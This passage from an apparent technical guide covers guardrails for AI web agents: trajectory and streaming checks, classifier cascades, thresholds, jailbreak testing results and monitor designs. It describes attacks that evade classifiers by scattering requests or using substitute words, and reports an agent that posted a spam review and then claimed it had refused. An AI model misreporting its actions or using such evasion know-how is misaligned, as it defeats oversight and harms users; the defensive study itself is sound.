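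A trajectory check also includes the question, but a small guard model may not be able to read the question and the answer together. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3,950 tokens per trajectory in ATBench, a test set of 1,000 agent tasks. That is well over the input limit of most guard models, so the question and the answer may fall into different windows.

An output check needs the trajectory to catch an answer that looks fine but has a bad source. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's phone number and the agent gives one. The trajectory shows that the agent copied the number from a guest review, where a scammer had posted it, and never opened the hotel's contact page. An agent can also say that an order was cancelled when the shop's site had returned an error.

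Judging trajectories is a different task from moderating chat, and guard models built for chat mostly do it poorly. The table shows several models' results on ATBench, where about half the trajectories are unsafe. The last column is calculated from the precision that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | under 1% |
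| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 3.8% | under 1% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion (version "U") | 75.7% | about 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | about 40% |

If the example service blocked every answer that such a model flagged, it would withhold answers from about 190,000 harmless users a day at a 19% false-positive rate. The true number would probably be lower, because ATBench's safe trajectories include tasks in which the agent met an attack and handled it correctly, while most shopping tasks contain nothing so suspicious.

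### Holding the answer or streaming it

Chat services usually stream an answer, displaying it while the model is still writing. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off this creates when a check needs the whole text. The service can make the user wait until the check finishes, or it can display the text as it is written and risk showing harmful content before the check can flag it.

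A streaming guard judges partial answers instead. Kavumba and colleagues trained theirs, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful a partial answer is likely to become. They had four language models each continue every partial answer four times, scored the 16 results for harm and used the average as the training target. Of 813 harmful answers, the largest version flagged 92.6% in time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "In time" means by the end of the sentence in which the harm appeared, so a user could already have read most of that sentence.

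Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. StreamGuard's average F1 on six sets of answers was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for an earlier streaming guard from the Qwen3Guard family and 83.6 for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size that reads the whole answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard can also be slow to detect harm. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it caught about 67% of unsafe cases within the first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) in a harder test.

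*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until a guard has checked it. While the guard checks one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The user waits for the first sentence to pass and should notice little delay after that, as long as the guard keeps up. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, and it flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks every token before release.

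Checking an answer token by token can require very detailed training data. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced 29,000 exchanges with labels on individual tokens for an earlier monitor of this kind.

Running an ordinary guard after every sentence flags more harmless answers than using a streaming guard. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 95.3 on complete answers. When it checked the answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version.

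If a guard cuts off an answer while it is streaming, deleting the text already shown doesn't help once the user has read or saved it. A false alarm leaves a harmless user with only part of the answer, and for a web agent the missing part may include confirmation that a hotel booking went through. The harness should therefore report completed orders and sent messages from its own log, even when a check stops the answer.

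Holding the whole answer is usually the better choice for a web agent. Someone who has waited several minutes for a task loses little by waiting a few seconds more. Holding also helps catch harm that builds up gradually. In (c), a guard that released one sentence at a time might release details of the organiser's Monday and Tuesday before the pattern became clear. Tests of streaming guards are a poor guide to such cases, because in 91% of the answers Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, the first sentence was the harmful one.

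### Judging the trajectory before the reply

AgentDoG 1.5, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in May 2026, holds back the agent's draft reply and checks it together with the trajectory. Liu and colleagues tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use files, websites and other tools.

The system has three stages. In the first, the agent works as usual while a proxy copies each event to the guardrail. In the second, a formatter arranges these events, including the user's messages, tool calls and their results, into one record. When the draft reply is ready, AgentDoG 1.5 writes an analysis of the record and gives a verdict, and the service either delivers the reply or blocks it. The third stage is a dashboard that stores the events, verdicts and delays so an operator can trace a blocked reply to the step that caused the problem.

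The table gives the number of unsafe replies that still reached the user. The AgentHazard row covers one category from that benchmark, in which the agent leaks hidden instructions or details of its tools.

| Test | No guardrail | Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8 billion | AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety, 16 cases | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
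| AgentHazard, 260 cases | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench, 35 cases | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

The larger AgentDoG model stopped between a third and two-thirds of the unsafe replies. Its clearest advantage was on AgentHazard, where the two older guards stopped none. Llama Guard 3 did about as well on the other two tests, which are small. Liu and colleagues report no false-block rate for this experiment, so some of the improvement may come from blocking too readily.

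The service has to wait for the guard's verdict, which comes after an analysis of roughly 300 to 500 tokens. The reported timings imply a wait of about 5 seconds per reply for the small model and 8 to 11 for the larger one. The delay has been described as practical because the guard produces its first token in under a second, but that token comes well before the verdict. Llama Guard 3 writes only three or four tokens and takes about a tenth of a second.

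The delay is also their main reason for not checking every tool call. A long task can involve dozens or even hundreds of sequential calls, and at 9 seconds per check, checking 50 of them would add seven and a half minutes. Their other reason is compatibility, since agent frameworks differ in where developers can insert a check, but the widely used ones allow one just before the reply.

These are good reasons not to run a slow model on every call, but they don't rule out the lighter action checks described earlier. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tool calls, and human approval for high-risk actions.

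A check on the final reply can't undo what the agent has already done. Many of the original CIK-Bench attacks cause harm through actions the agent takes before that reply, so Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 cases in which the final reply could reveal the harm. In ClawSafety, a reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. Blocking that reply improves the score but would not reverse a real transfer.

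Uber's output check has the same limitation. In (b), AgentDoG 1.5 might well detect the new accounts and the message to the woman, but she would already have received it. The service could still withhold her address from the reply and stop the user from sending another message.

### Refusing, redacting and repairing

AgentDoG 1.5 either delivers a reply or blocks it. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which can also edit a reply. The system protects research agents, which plan a series of searches, collect web sources and write a report. Separate guards check the user's input, the plan, the sources and the finished report.

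The input and output guards use the same severity scale:

| Severity | Response | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuse | Help with crime, sexual content, hate, misinformation |
| 2 | Redact or rewrite, then continue | Private information, abusive language, excessive demands on computing |
| 1 | Repair, then continue | Broken formatting, poor-quality text |
| 0 | Leave unchanged | Everything else |

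The scale sets severity by category, which makes it simple to apply but sometimes leads to the wrong response. A home address is level 2, and redacting it is right for (c), but in (b) the service should refuse the whole request. Misinformation is level 3, but one false claim in a long travel report needs only a correction.

Rewriting can also change what the user gets. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a 50,000-word strategy with at least 2,000 examples. The input guard classes the request as excessive and reduces it to 3,000 words with 10 to 15 examples. A service that edits a request or an answer should tell the user what it changed. Deleting a sensitive passage is safer than having a model rephrase it, because the new wording may keep the harmful fact or introduce a false one. The output check should run again on the edited text.

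When a guard's confidence is low, DeepResearchGuard asks the user to confirm or change the guard's decision. This can work for a researcher who wants to avoid unreliable sources, but like any user confirmation, it gives no protection against a harmful user. The example service would have to send low-confidence cases to its own reviewer or withhold the disputed passage.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 queries with five underlying models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The guards raised the defence success rate, their main measure of safety, by an average of 16.5 percentage points, to between 54% and 61%. Needless refusals fell from about 14–15% to 6–7% for four of the models, but rose from 4% to 6% for GPT-4o.

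Adding the guards one at a time to a system built on o4-mini shows where the improvement came from.

| Guards in use | Defence success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Input, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The input guard accounts for more than half of the gain and the output guard for 3.6 points. The order of the guards favours the input guard, because each later guard could improve only on what the earlier ones had missed. But the output guard was also weak, missing 41% to 61% of harmful reports depending on the model, though it wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. The guard on sources did worse, detecting at most 35% of harmful references.

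With all four guards, the average score for report quality in the o4-mini test also rose, by 0.61 on a five-point scale. A language model assigned these scores, and on a sample of 30 reports it averaged 4.48, compared with 4.04 from doctoral students. The comparison between guarded and unguarded reports would still be fair if the model scored every report higher than people would by the same amount, but not if it gave higher scores to text that another model had tidied up. The published student ratings can't be used to check this because they don't separate guarded reports from unguarded ones.

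The guards added between 4.8 and 7.3 minutes to each query, bringing the average to between 7.8 and 11.1 minutes. Fetching web pages and waiting for people to confirm decisions took up part of that time. A user might accept this wait for a long research report but not for a hotel search. For services that need faster answers, Huang and colleagues suggest keeping only the input and output guards, dropping human confirmation or using a smaller guard model.

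### Fixed tests for personal data and credentials

Some items should never appear in an answer, whatever the request, and fixed tests can find many of them without a model. These tests are fast enough for the service to run on every answer before any model check.

The most reliable test compares the answer with secrets the service already holds, such as session tokens, saved passwords and the agent's hidden instructions. An exact match is almost never a coincidence. This test would catch instructions copied word for word, one of the leaks in the AgentHazard cases, but not a paraphrase of them.

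Other credentials have a recognisable format. Many access keys begin with a fixed prefix, and the last digit of a payment card number is a checksum calculated from the other digits. Only about one in ten random numbers of the right length passes the checksum, so the test removes most false matches with parcel and order numbers. The service can replace a matching credential with a label such as "card number removed" and deliver the rest of the answer. Its log should record the type of match but not the credential.

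Phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses need more care because they are often what the user wants. A match should only flag the passage for the exchange check. The trajectory can help by showing whether a number came from a hotel's contact page or a leaked customer list.

If a service streams its answers, it has to hold back enough text to cover the longest pattern it checks for. Otherwise, the user could see the first twelve digits of a card number before the last four complete the match.

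These tests find data with a fixed format, such as credentials. They would miss a sentence like "She usually leaves the house at ten past six", which may be the most dangerous one in the answer.

### Request (c), from question to answer

The intent classifier allows the user's question about the running-club organiser but labels it as concerning a named private person. The agent reads the club's website, a staff page at her workplace and her public posts on an exercise app. None of these pages contains an injected instruction, and the agent only reads, so the page and action checks have nothing to stop.

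The draft answer begins with the club's history and ends with a timetable of the organiser's ordinary day. The service holds the draft for checking. The fixed tests find no credentials but flag an email address and a street name. The exchange check then compares the draft with the request and the service's policy, which bans tracking a person's movements without consent. The request shows that the timetable describes someone other than the user, and nothing indicates that she consented.

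For each flagged passage, the service looks up the source in the trajectory:

| Passage in the draft | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| She founded the club and organises its spring race | Club website | Keep |
| The club's email address | Club contact page | Keep |
| The club meets in the park on Tuesdays at seven | Club notice | Keep, because the club publishes it to invite people |
| Her job title | Staff page | Keep |
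| The street where she probably lives | Inferred from where her posted runs begin | Remove |
| When she leaves home, works and returns | Combined from all the sources | Remove |

The check's decision depends on whether the agent is passing on what the club announced or working out where one person will be. A rule that removed only information from private sources would leave the timetable in place, because every source in the table is public, while a rule that removed every time and place would also delete the club's meeting, which anyone may attend.

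After deleting the two passages, the service repeats the exchange check. Suppose a remaining sentence mentions that she runs the same route from her front door every morning before work. The user could combine this with her job title and a map to work out much of what the service removed, so the service must delete that sentence too. The user then receives the club's history, its contact address and a short note that the answer leaves out details about a private person's home and movements.

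A user with an ordinary interest in the club has lost nothing useful. If the user then asks what time she leaves for work, the whole request is harmful. The intent classifier should block it, and if the classifier misses it, the exchange check should withhold the entire answer.

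## Routing requests and setting thresholds

The example service now has several checks, each with its own errors. The way it combines them also affects how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless users it blocks. It can let every check block on its own, or it can use a check that needs little compute to decide which requests a more compute-intensive one will examine.

### Two ways to join checks

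Suppose the service has two intent classifiers, the second of which takes more compute to run. The first has a recall r₁ of 90% and a false-positive rate f₁ of 2%. The second has a recall r₂ of 95% and a false-positive rate f₂ of 1%.

If either check may block, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it. If the two checks err independently, the chance of that is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). The same reasoning applies to harmless requests, which get through only when neither check flags them:

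recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

With escalation, the cheap check cannot block anything. It passes most requests and sends the ones it flags to the costly check, which decides. The service then blocks a request only when both checks flag it:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false-block rate = f₁ × f₂

Blocking a request when either check flags it therefore raises both recall and false blocks, while escalation lowers both. The table applies the formulas to a day's traffic of 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless requests.

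| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Costly calls | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 900 | 19,980 | 0 | 4% |
| Costly check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 | 9% |
| Either may block | 995 | 29,770 | 979,120 | 3% |
| Escalation | 855 | 200 | 20,880 | 81% |

Under escalation, the costly check runs only on the 20,880 requests that the cheap check flags, of which 900 are harmful and 19,980 are harmless. If either check can block a request on its own, the costly check has to run on every request the cheap check does not flag.

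Escalation misses 95 more harmful requests a day than the costly check alone, but it blocks about 9,800 fewer harmless ones and needs only 2% of the calls.

The vocabulary in request (d) could easily trigger a low-compute check. If either check can block a request on its own, the woman then gets no help. If the low-compute check escalates the request instead, the high-compute check can detect that she is the one receiving the messages, and she only waits a little longer.

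A service will normally use both arrangements. The rule gate and the classifier can each block on their own, and any of the request, action and output checks can stop a task. Escalation is more useful within a stage, where two checks judge the same material.

### When errors go together

The formulas assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. Real checks often fail on the same requests, especially if they were trained on similar data. An unusual description of a scam may get past both, and a harmless question full of alarming words may trigger both.

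The next table compares independent errors with complete overlap, in which the more resource-intensive check gets a case wrong only when the lighter check does too.

| Arrangement | Caught, independent errors | Caught, complete overlap | Wrongly blocked, independent errors | Wrongly blocked, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may block | 995 | 950 | 29,770 | 19,980 |
| Escalation | 855 | 900 | 200 | 9,990 |

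If the costly check already catches every harmful request that the cheap one does, adding the cheap check as a second blocker only doubles the false blocks. Escalation blocks as many harmless requests as the costly check alone and catches 50 fewer harmful ones, so its only advantage is that it calls the costly check less often.

The estimate of 200 false blocks a day under escalation is the least reliable number. It depends on the second check wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless requests it receives. The first check escalates those requests because they resemble harmful ones, so the actual rate could be higher. At 20%, the service would block about 4,000 harmless requests a day.

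The service should therefore measure the high-compute check's false-positive rate on harmless requests that the low-compute check has flagged. If either check can block a request on its own, it is more useful to measure how many of the harmful requests missed by the low-compute check are caught by the high-compute one.

Escalation also leaves the first check's misses undetected, because the second check receives only the requests that the first one flags. To find some of them, the service can send the second check a random sample of unflagged requests. A 1% sample would add about 9,800 calls a day but would contain, on average, only one of the 100 harmful requests that the first check missed, so the service also needs a set of known harmful requests to run through both checks.

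### A cheap gate in front of a slow guardrail

Koutidis and colleagues tested both arrangements on their security-log model, which they protected with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. With this guardrail, a log line that passes the input check takes three model calls in sequence: one to check the line, one to run the main model and one to check the answer. A line blocked at the input takes only the first call.

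The experiment used the toolkit's standard checks, with some wording changed for security logs, and a 14-billion-parameter model running on a single Apple computer. When asked directly whether each of the 1,200 test lines was an attack, the model caught 25% of the 200 hostile lines, with a median delay of 0.31 seconds. The full guardrail caught 94.5%, with a median delay of 14.14 seconds.

They then tried to reduce the cost by putting a cheaper check in front.

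| Arrangement | Recall | Ordinary lines blocked | Calls per line | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardrail | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Rule gate that can only block, then guardrail | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model, with only its flags going to the guardrail | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |
| Small model, with the guardrail confirming its "harmless" verdicts | 95.0% | not reported | 3.64 | not reported |

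Without the rule gate, the full guardrail missed only one of the 50 disguised lines the gate was built to catch, so adding it raised recall by just half a point. The median delay hardly changed because the typical line is harmless, matches no rule and still needs all three calls.

The fall from 3.00 to 2.88 calls overstates the saving. Those figures include three calls for every line that reaches the guardrail, but a line blocked at the input takes only one. With those lines counted correctly, the gate reduces the average from about 2.68 to 2.64 calls. The saving would also be smaller in most services because a sixth of the test lines were hostile, far more than most services would receive. If one request in 1,000 were hostile and a quarter of those used one of the four disguises, the gate would save less than one call per 1,000 requests.

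A rule gate is worth having because it is fast and exact, but a service shouldn't expect it to save enough model calls to cover its cost.

Screening with the small model, which has 3 billion parameters, saved far more time, but the two checks together missed 84 of the 200 hostile lines, compared with 11 for the full guardrail alone. Under escalation, the guardrail sees only the lines the small model flags, so overall recall can't exceed the small model's. If the guardrail caught about 95% of the hostile lines it received, the small model must have flagged only about 61% of them. At an overall recall of 58%, the example service would let 420 harmful requests through each day instead of 55.

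Having the guardrail confirm the small model's "harmless" verdicts restored recall. But most lines are harmless, so most now needed a call to the small model as well as the guardrail's three. The average was 3.64 calls per line, compared with three without the small model. Counting calls to the two models equally overstates the extra computation, but Koutidis and colleagues report that the gain in speed disappeared too.

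They conclude that it would be better to reduce the compute the guardrail itself uses, for example by getting the input and output verdicts from one call and reusing verdicts for repeated log lines. Reuse would help a web agent less, because people word their requests in many different ways.

The poor recall came from a weak gate, not from escalation itself. A small general-purpose model with a prompt is a convenient gate, but a classifier trained for the task, with a low threshold for flagging, can do much better.

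### From two classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic's work on protecting its chat models covers both arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's prompt, another checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can block the exchange.

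The main threat was the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. In a sample of prompts from adversarial testing, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only trained refusals. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the trained refusals and the input classifier. That figure accounts for any tendency of the safeguards to miss the same attacks, which testing each classifier separately would not show.

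About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for real use.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds. With the same constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version limited to chemical weapons blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase in refusals would mean 3,800 more a day at the example service.

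*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) rebuilt the defence in three stages, starting with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together and updates its score as the answer grows. With separate classifiers, an attacker could scatter a request through harmless text or get an answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

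Next they added escalation. A small classifier, at about a third of the large one's cost, screened every exchange and escalated about 10% of them. The average cost of such a cascade is:

cost per exchange = cost of the small check + share escalated × cost of the large check

If the large check uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 1/3 for the small check plus 0.10 for escalated requests, or about 0.43. The small check accounts for 77% of that, so lowering the escalation rate further would save little. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer model and faster software had already reduced compute threefold, so escalation itself reduced it less than twofold.

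Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small check with a linear probe to reduce computation. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score for harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters.

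Training a probe to score unfinished answers takes care because a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, then gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, which avoids penalising the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

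In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The service then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.4, for a combined probability of about 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary escalation would let the exchange through on the classifier's score alone, but the combined score would block it because the probe's high score outweighs the classifier's low one.

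Combining scores works best when the checks make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well. The correlations cover only attacks, so they can't be used to tell whether the probe and the classifier tend to flag the same harmless requests.

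The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
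| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well supported, but the evidence on refusals is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the step from the cascade to the probe increased them.

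It is also unclear whether the final system resists attacks better than the cascade. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability. At the cascade's rate, they would have expected fewer than two. Expert testers outside the main programme broke the cascade with methods that worked across the test questions, but only with considerable effort and automated tools.

A web-agent company can copy the exchange classifier and the cascade, but it can build a probe only if it has access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model has that access, while one that rents a model through an ordinary API usually doesn't. Refusal rates may not be as low for a web agent, because many harmless users ask one to find a person or open an account, whereas few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents.

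### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses escalation in ChatGPT agent, but the first step is a fast classifier that checks whether a piece of text is about biology, rather than whether it is harmful. If the text is about biology, a slower reasoning model places it on the scale of biological threats described earlier and determines whether the user may see it. The system scans all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

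OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe newer versions that also cover chemistry and cybersecurity. Both models have several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the reasoning model. Letting any classifier escalate raises recall, and OpenAI relies on the reasoning model to keep false blocks down.

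For some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers, which take little compute, also monitor the answer as the model writes it. If one finds a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The text resumes if the check finds no harm, so a false alarm from the classifier only delays the answer.

Recognising a request's topic is easier than judging its purpose. For the example service, a topic classifier could escalate requests that involve a named private person, including (b), (c) and (d), without having to distinguish the harasser in (b) from the victim in (d). The drawback is that the costly check's workload depends on how popular the topic is, so a topic such as "shopping" would send it a large part of the service's traffic.

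For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the two-tier system's overall recall on deliberately difficult examples. The last column shows what overall recall would be if a flag on either the prompt or the answer counted as a catch and the errors were independent.

| Subject | Prompt | Answer | Overall | Overall if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

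OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the overall figure. If it counted a flag at either point, the two checks' cybersecurity errors overlap heavily. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one point, whereas independent errors would have raised it by 15. Such overlap is likely when the same reasoning model applies the same policy at both points. The prompt check can still be useful for stopping a task earlier.

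The recall figures come without a false-block rate, so it is unclear how many harmless users the monitor stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A web-agent service could similarly offer a version of the agent that can read pages but not log in or send messages. This would suit a doubtful security question better than request (b), where finding the address is itself harmful.

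The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds and found widely effective cybersecurity jailbreaks in each round, often within hours. The institute had more access than an ordinary attacker, including the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

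With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked. It examines the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and it can pause or end the conversation. This avoids a wait at every step, but OpenAI warns that the agent can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. The example service could use a similar monitor while the agent reads and compares pages, but it should wait for a verdict before sending a message or placing an order.

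### Choosing thresholds for the whole system

A check that only escalates requests should usually have a lower threshold than one that blocks them. Suppose the service lowers the cheap classifier's threshold so that it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. If the classifier blocked every request it flagged, it would stop 99,900 harmless requests a day, which would be intolerable. As the first stage of a cascade, it compares well with the other arrangements if the two stages' errors are independent.

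| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Costly calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation, original threshold | 855 | 200 | 20,880 |
| Escalation, lower threshold | 940 | 999 | 100,890 |
| Costly check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Either may block, original threshold | 995 | 29,770 | 979,120 |

Lowering the threshold catches about 85 more harmful requests and blocks about 800 more harmless ones, roughly nine extra false blocks for each extra catch. Running the costly check on every request would catch only about ten more harmful requests beyond that and block another 9,000 harmless ones, more than 900 for each extra catch.

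The service has to decide how many wrong blocks it will accept to stop one more harmful request. If it will accept 50, it should lower the threshold but not run the costly check on every request. The number should depend on the harm, so a service might accept more wrong blocks to prevent stalking than to prevent a misleading product review.

Sharma and colleagues set their two classifiers' thresholds together, trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within limits on false positives. Refusals could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by no more than 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Using two limits kept the system usable for ordinary people without requiring near-perfect results on the hardest harmless prompts.

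A web-agent service has to share its limit on disrupted harmless tasks among more checks. Suppose the example service is willing to disrupt 1,000 harmless tasks a day, about 0.1% of the total. If the request and output checks disrupt 200 each, 600 remain for the page and action checks. With nine steps per task, those checks could wrongly stop only about one step in 15,000. The best page guard in Cao and colleagues' tests had a false-alarm rate about 30 times higher, so the service should not end a task whenever that guard flags a page. It could send the page to a more careful check, or have the agent ignore it and continue elsewhere.

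Public test data is only a starting point for setting a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, nearly twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%. For the final system, they ran a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking it. A new service can do the same to find out how many requests a threshold would escalate before it buys the computing capacity to handle them.

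Thresholds can also differ between accounts. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers a higher risk for cyber abuse, and it monitors more of their activity. The example service could lower the escalation threshold for an account with a confirmed violation, since flags on such accounts are more often right. A mistaken assessment would then usually cause only a short delay for the user, because the check that receives escalated requests would still decide whether to block.

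### When the costly check does not answer

Escalation makes the service depend on a second model that may be slow or unavailable. If 1% of the 20,880 daily escalations at the original threshold time out, about 200 harmless requests and nine harmful ones are affected. The service can fail closed and block them all, which roughly doubles its false blocks, or fail open and let the nine harmful requests through.

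An outage of the second check that lasts a full day has much larger effects. If the service fails closed, the first check alone decides what to block, and it blocks 19,980 harmless requests. If the service fails open, it has no working intent classifier. A reasonable compromise is to retry the second check once, then let the agent do only low-risk work, such as comparing products. Requests to find or contact a private person would wait until the second check is working again.

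Errors in the connecting software can undo a correct verdict. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier flagged an answer, but a programming error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens, so the attack appeared to have defeated the whole system. In a browser, a similar error could let the agent click "Send" after the action check had blocked it. The harness should therefore wait for explicit approval before each action, rather than treat the absence of a block as permission.

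### The route of each test request

The rule gate blocks request (a) before it reaches a classifier. The lightweight classifier flags both (b) and (d), and the compute-intensive one applies the written policy, blocking (b) and allowing (d).

Request (c) shows how the result of one stage can determine the checks in another. The classifier labels the request "named private person", so the service sends the finished answer to its most careful exchange check. If 2% of requests carried this label, the check would run about 20,000 times a day instead of a million.

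The label should not be the only trigger for the careful check. The classifier might fail to assign it, or a user might ask about a club and receive an answer that is mostly about its organiser. A lightweight check on every answer should also be able to trigger the careful check, for instance when it finds a person's name together with a street or a daily time. The timetable in (c) would then go without the careful check only if the classifier failed to assign the label and the lightweight check missed the pattern.

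## Testing the whole service

Most of the results so far come from developers who tested a single check on data they had chosen themselves. A service's operators also need to know how much harm gets through all the checks combined, how many harmless tasks fail, and whether a "block" actually stops the browser. They can find out in three rounds of tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

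### From single checks to live-like websites

In the first round, testers give each check labelled cases without running the agent. The page guard gets saved pages, the action check gets proposed clicks, and the exchange check gets finished answers with their requests. Each check should receive the same input it will have in service. If the live action check gets only a description of the click, a test that also supplies the user's request will probably overstate its recall. This round is quick, and testers can trace any error to the check that made it.

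In the second round, testers replay recorded tasks through all the stages. This can expose faults between the checks, such as a "named private person" label that never reaches the exchange check, or a timeout that the harness treats as approval. Testers can also measure the share of requests that the lightweight classifier escalates. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a block, such as whether it would have tried another route to the same goal.

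The third round runs the agent on copies of a shop, a forum and a mail service, because testing on real sites would send messages to real people. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. BrowserART uses 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks. The researchers watched the agents during the other 23, most of which needed the real internet.

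The test should score what happened on the site rather than what the agent said about it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.1 that typed and submitted a spam review, then replied that it could not help with spam. A scorer that checked only the reply would have recorded a refusal.

Testers also have to reset the sites between runs. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested browser agents against prompt injection and had to exclude a banking task because the correct balance changed during the experiment. The excluded runs included the only two apparently successful attacks on the newest models in multi-step tasks.

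### Five kinds of test cases

| Test set | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
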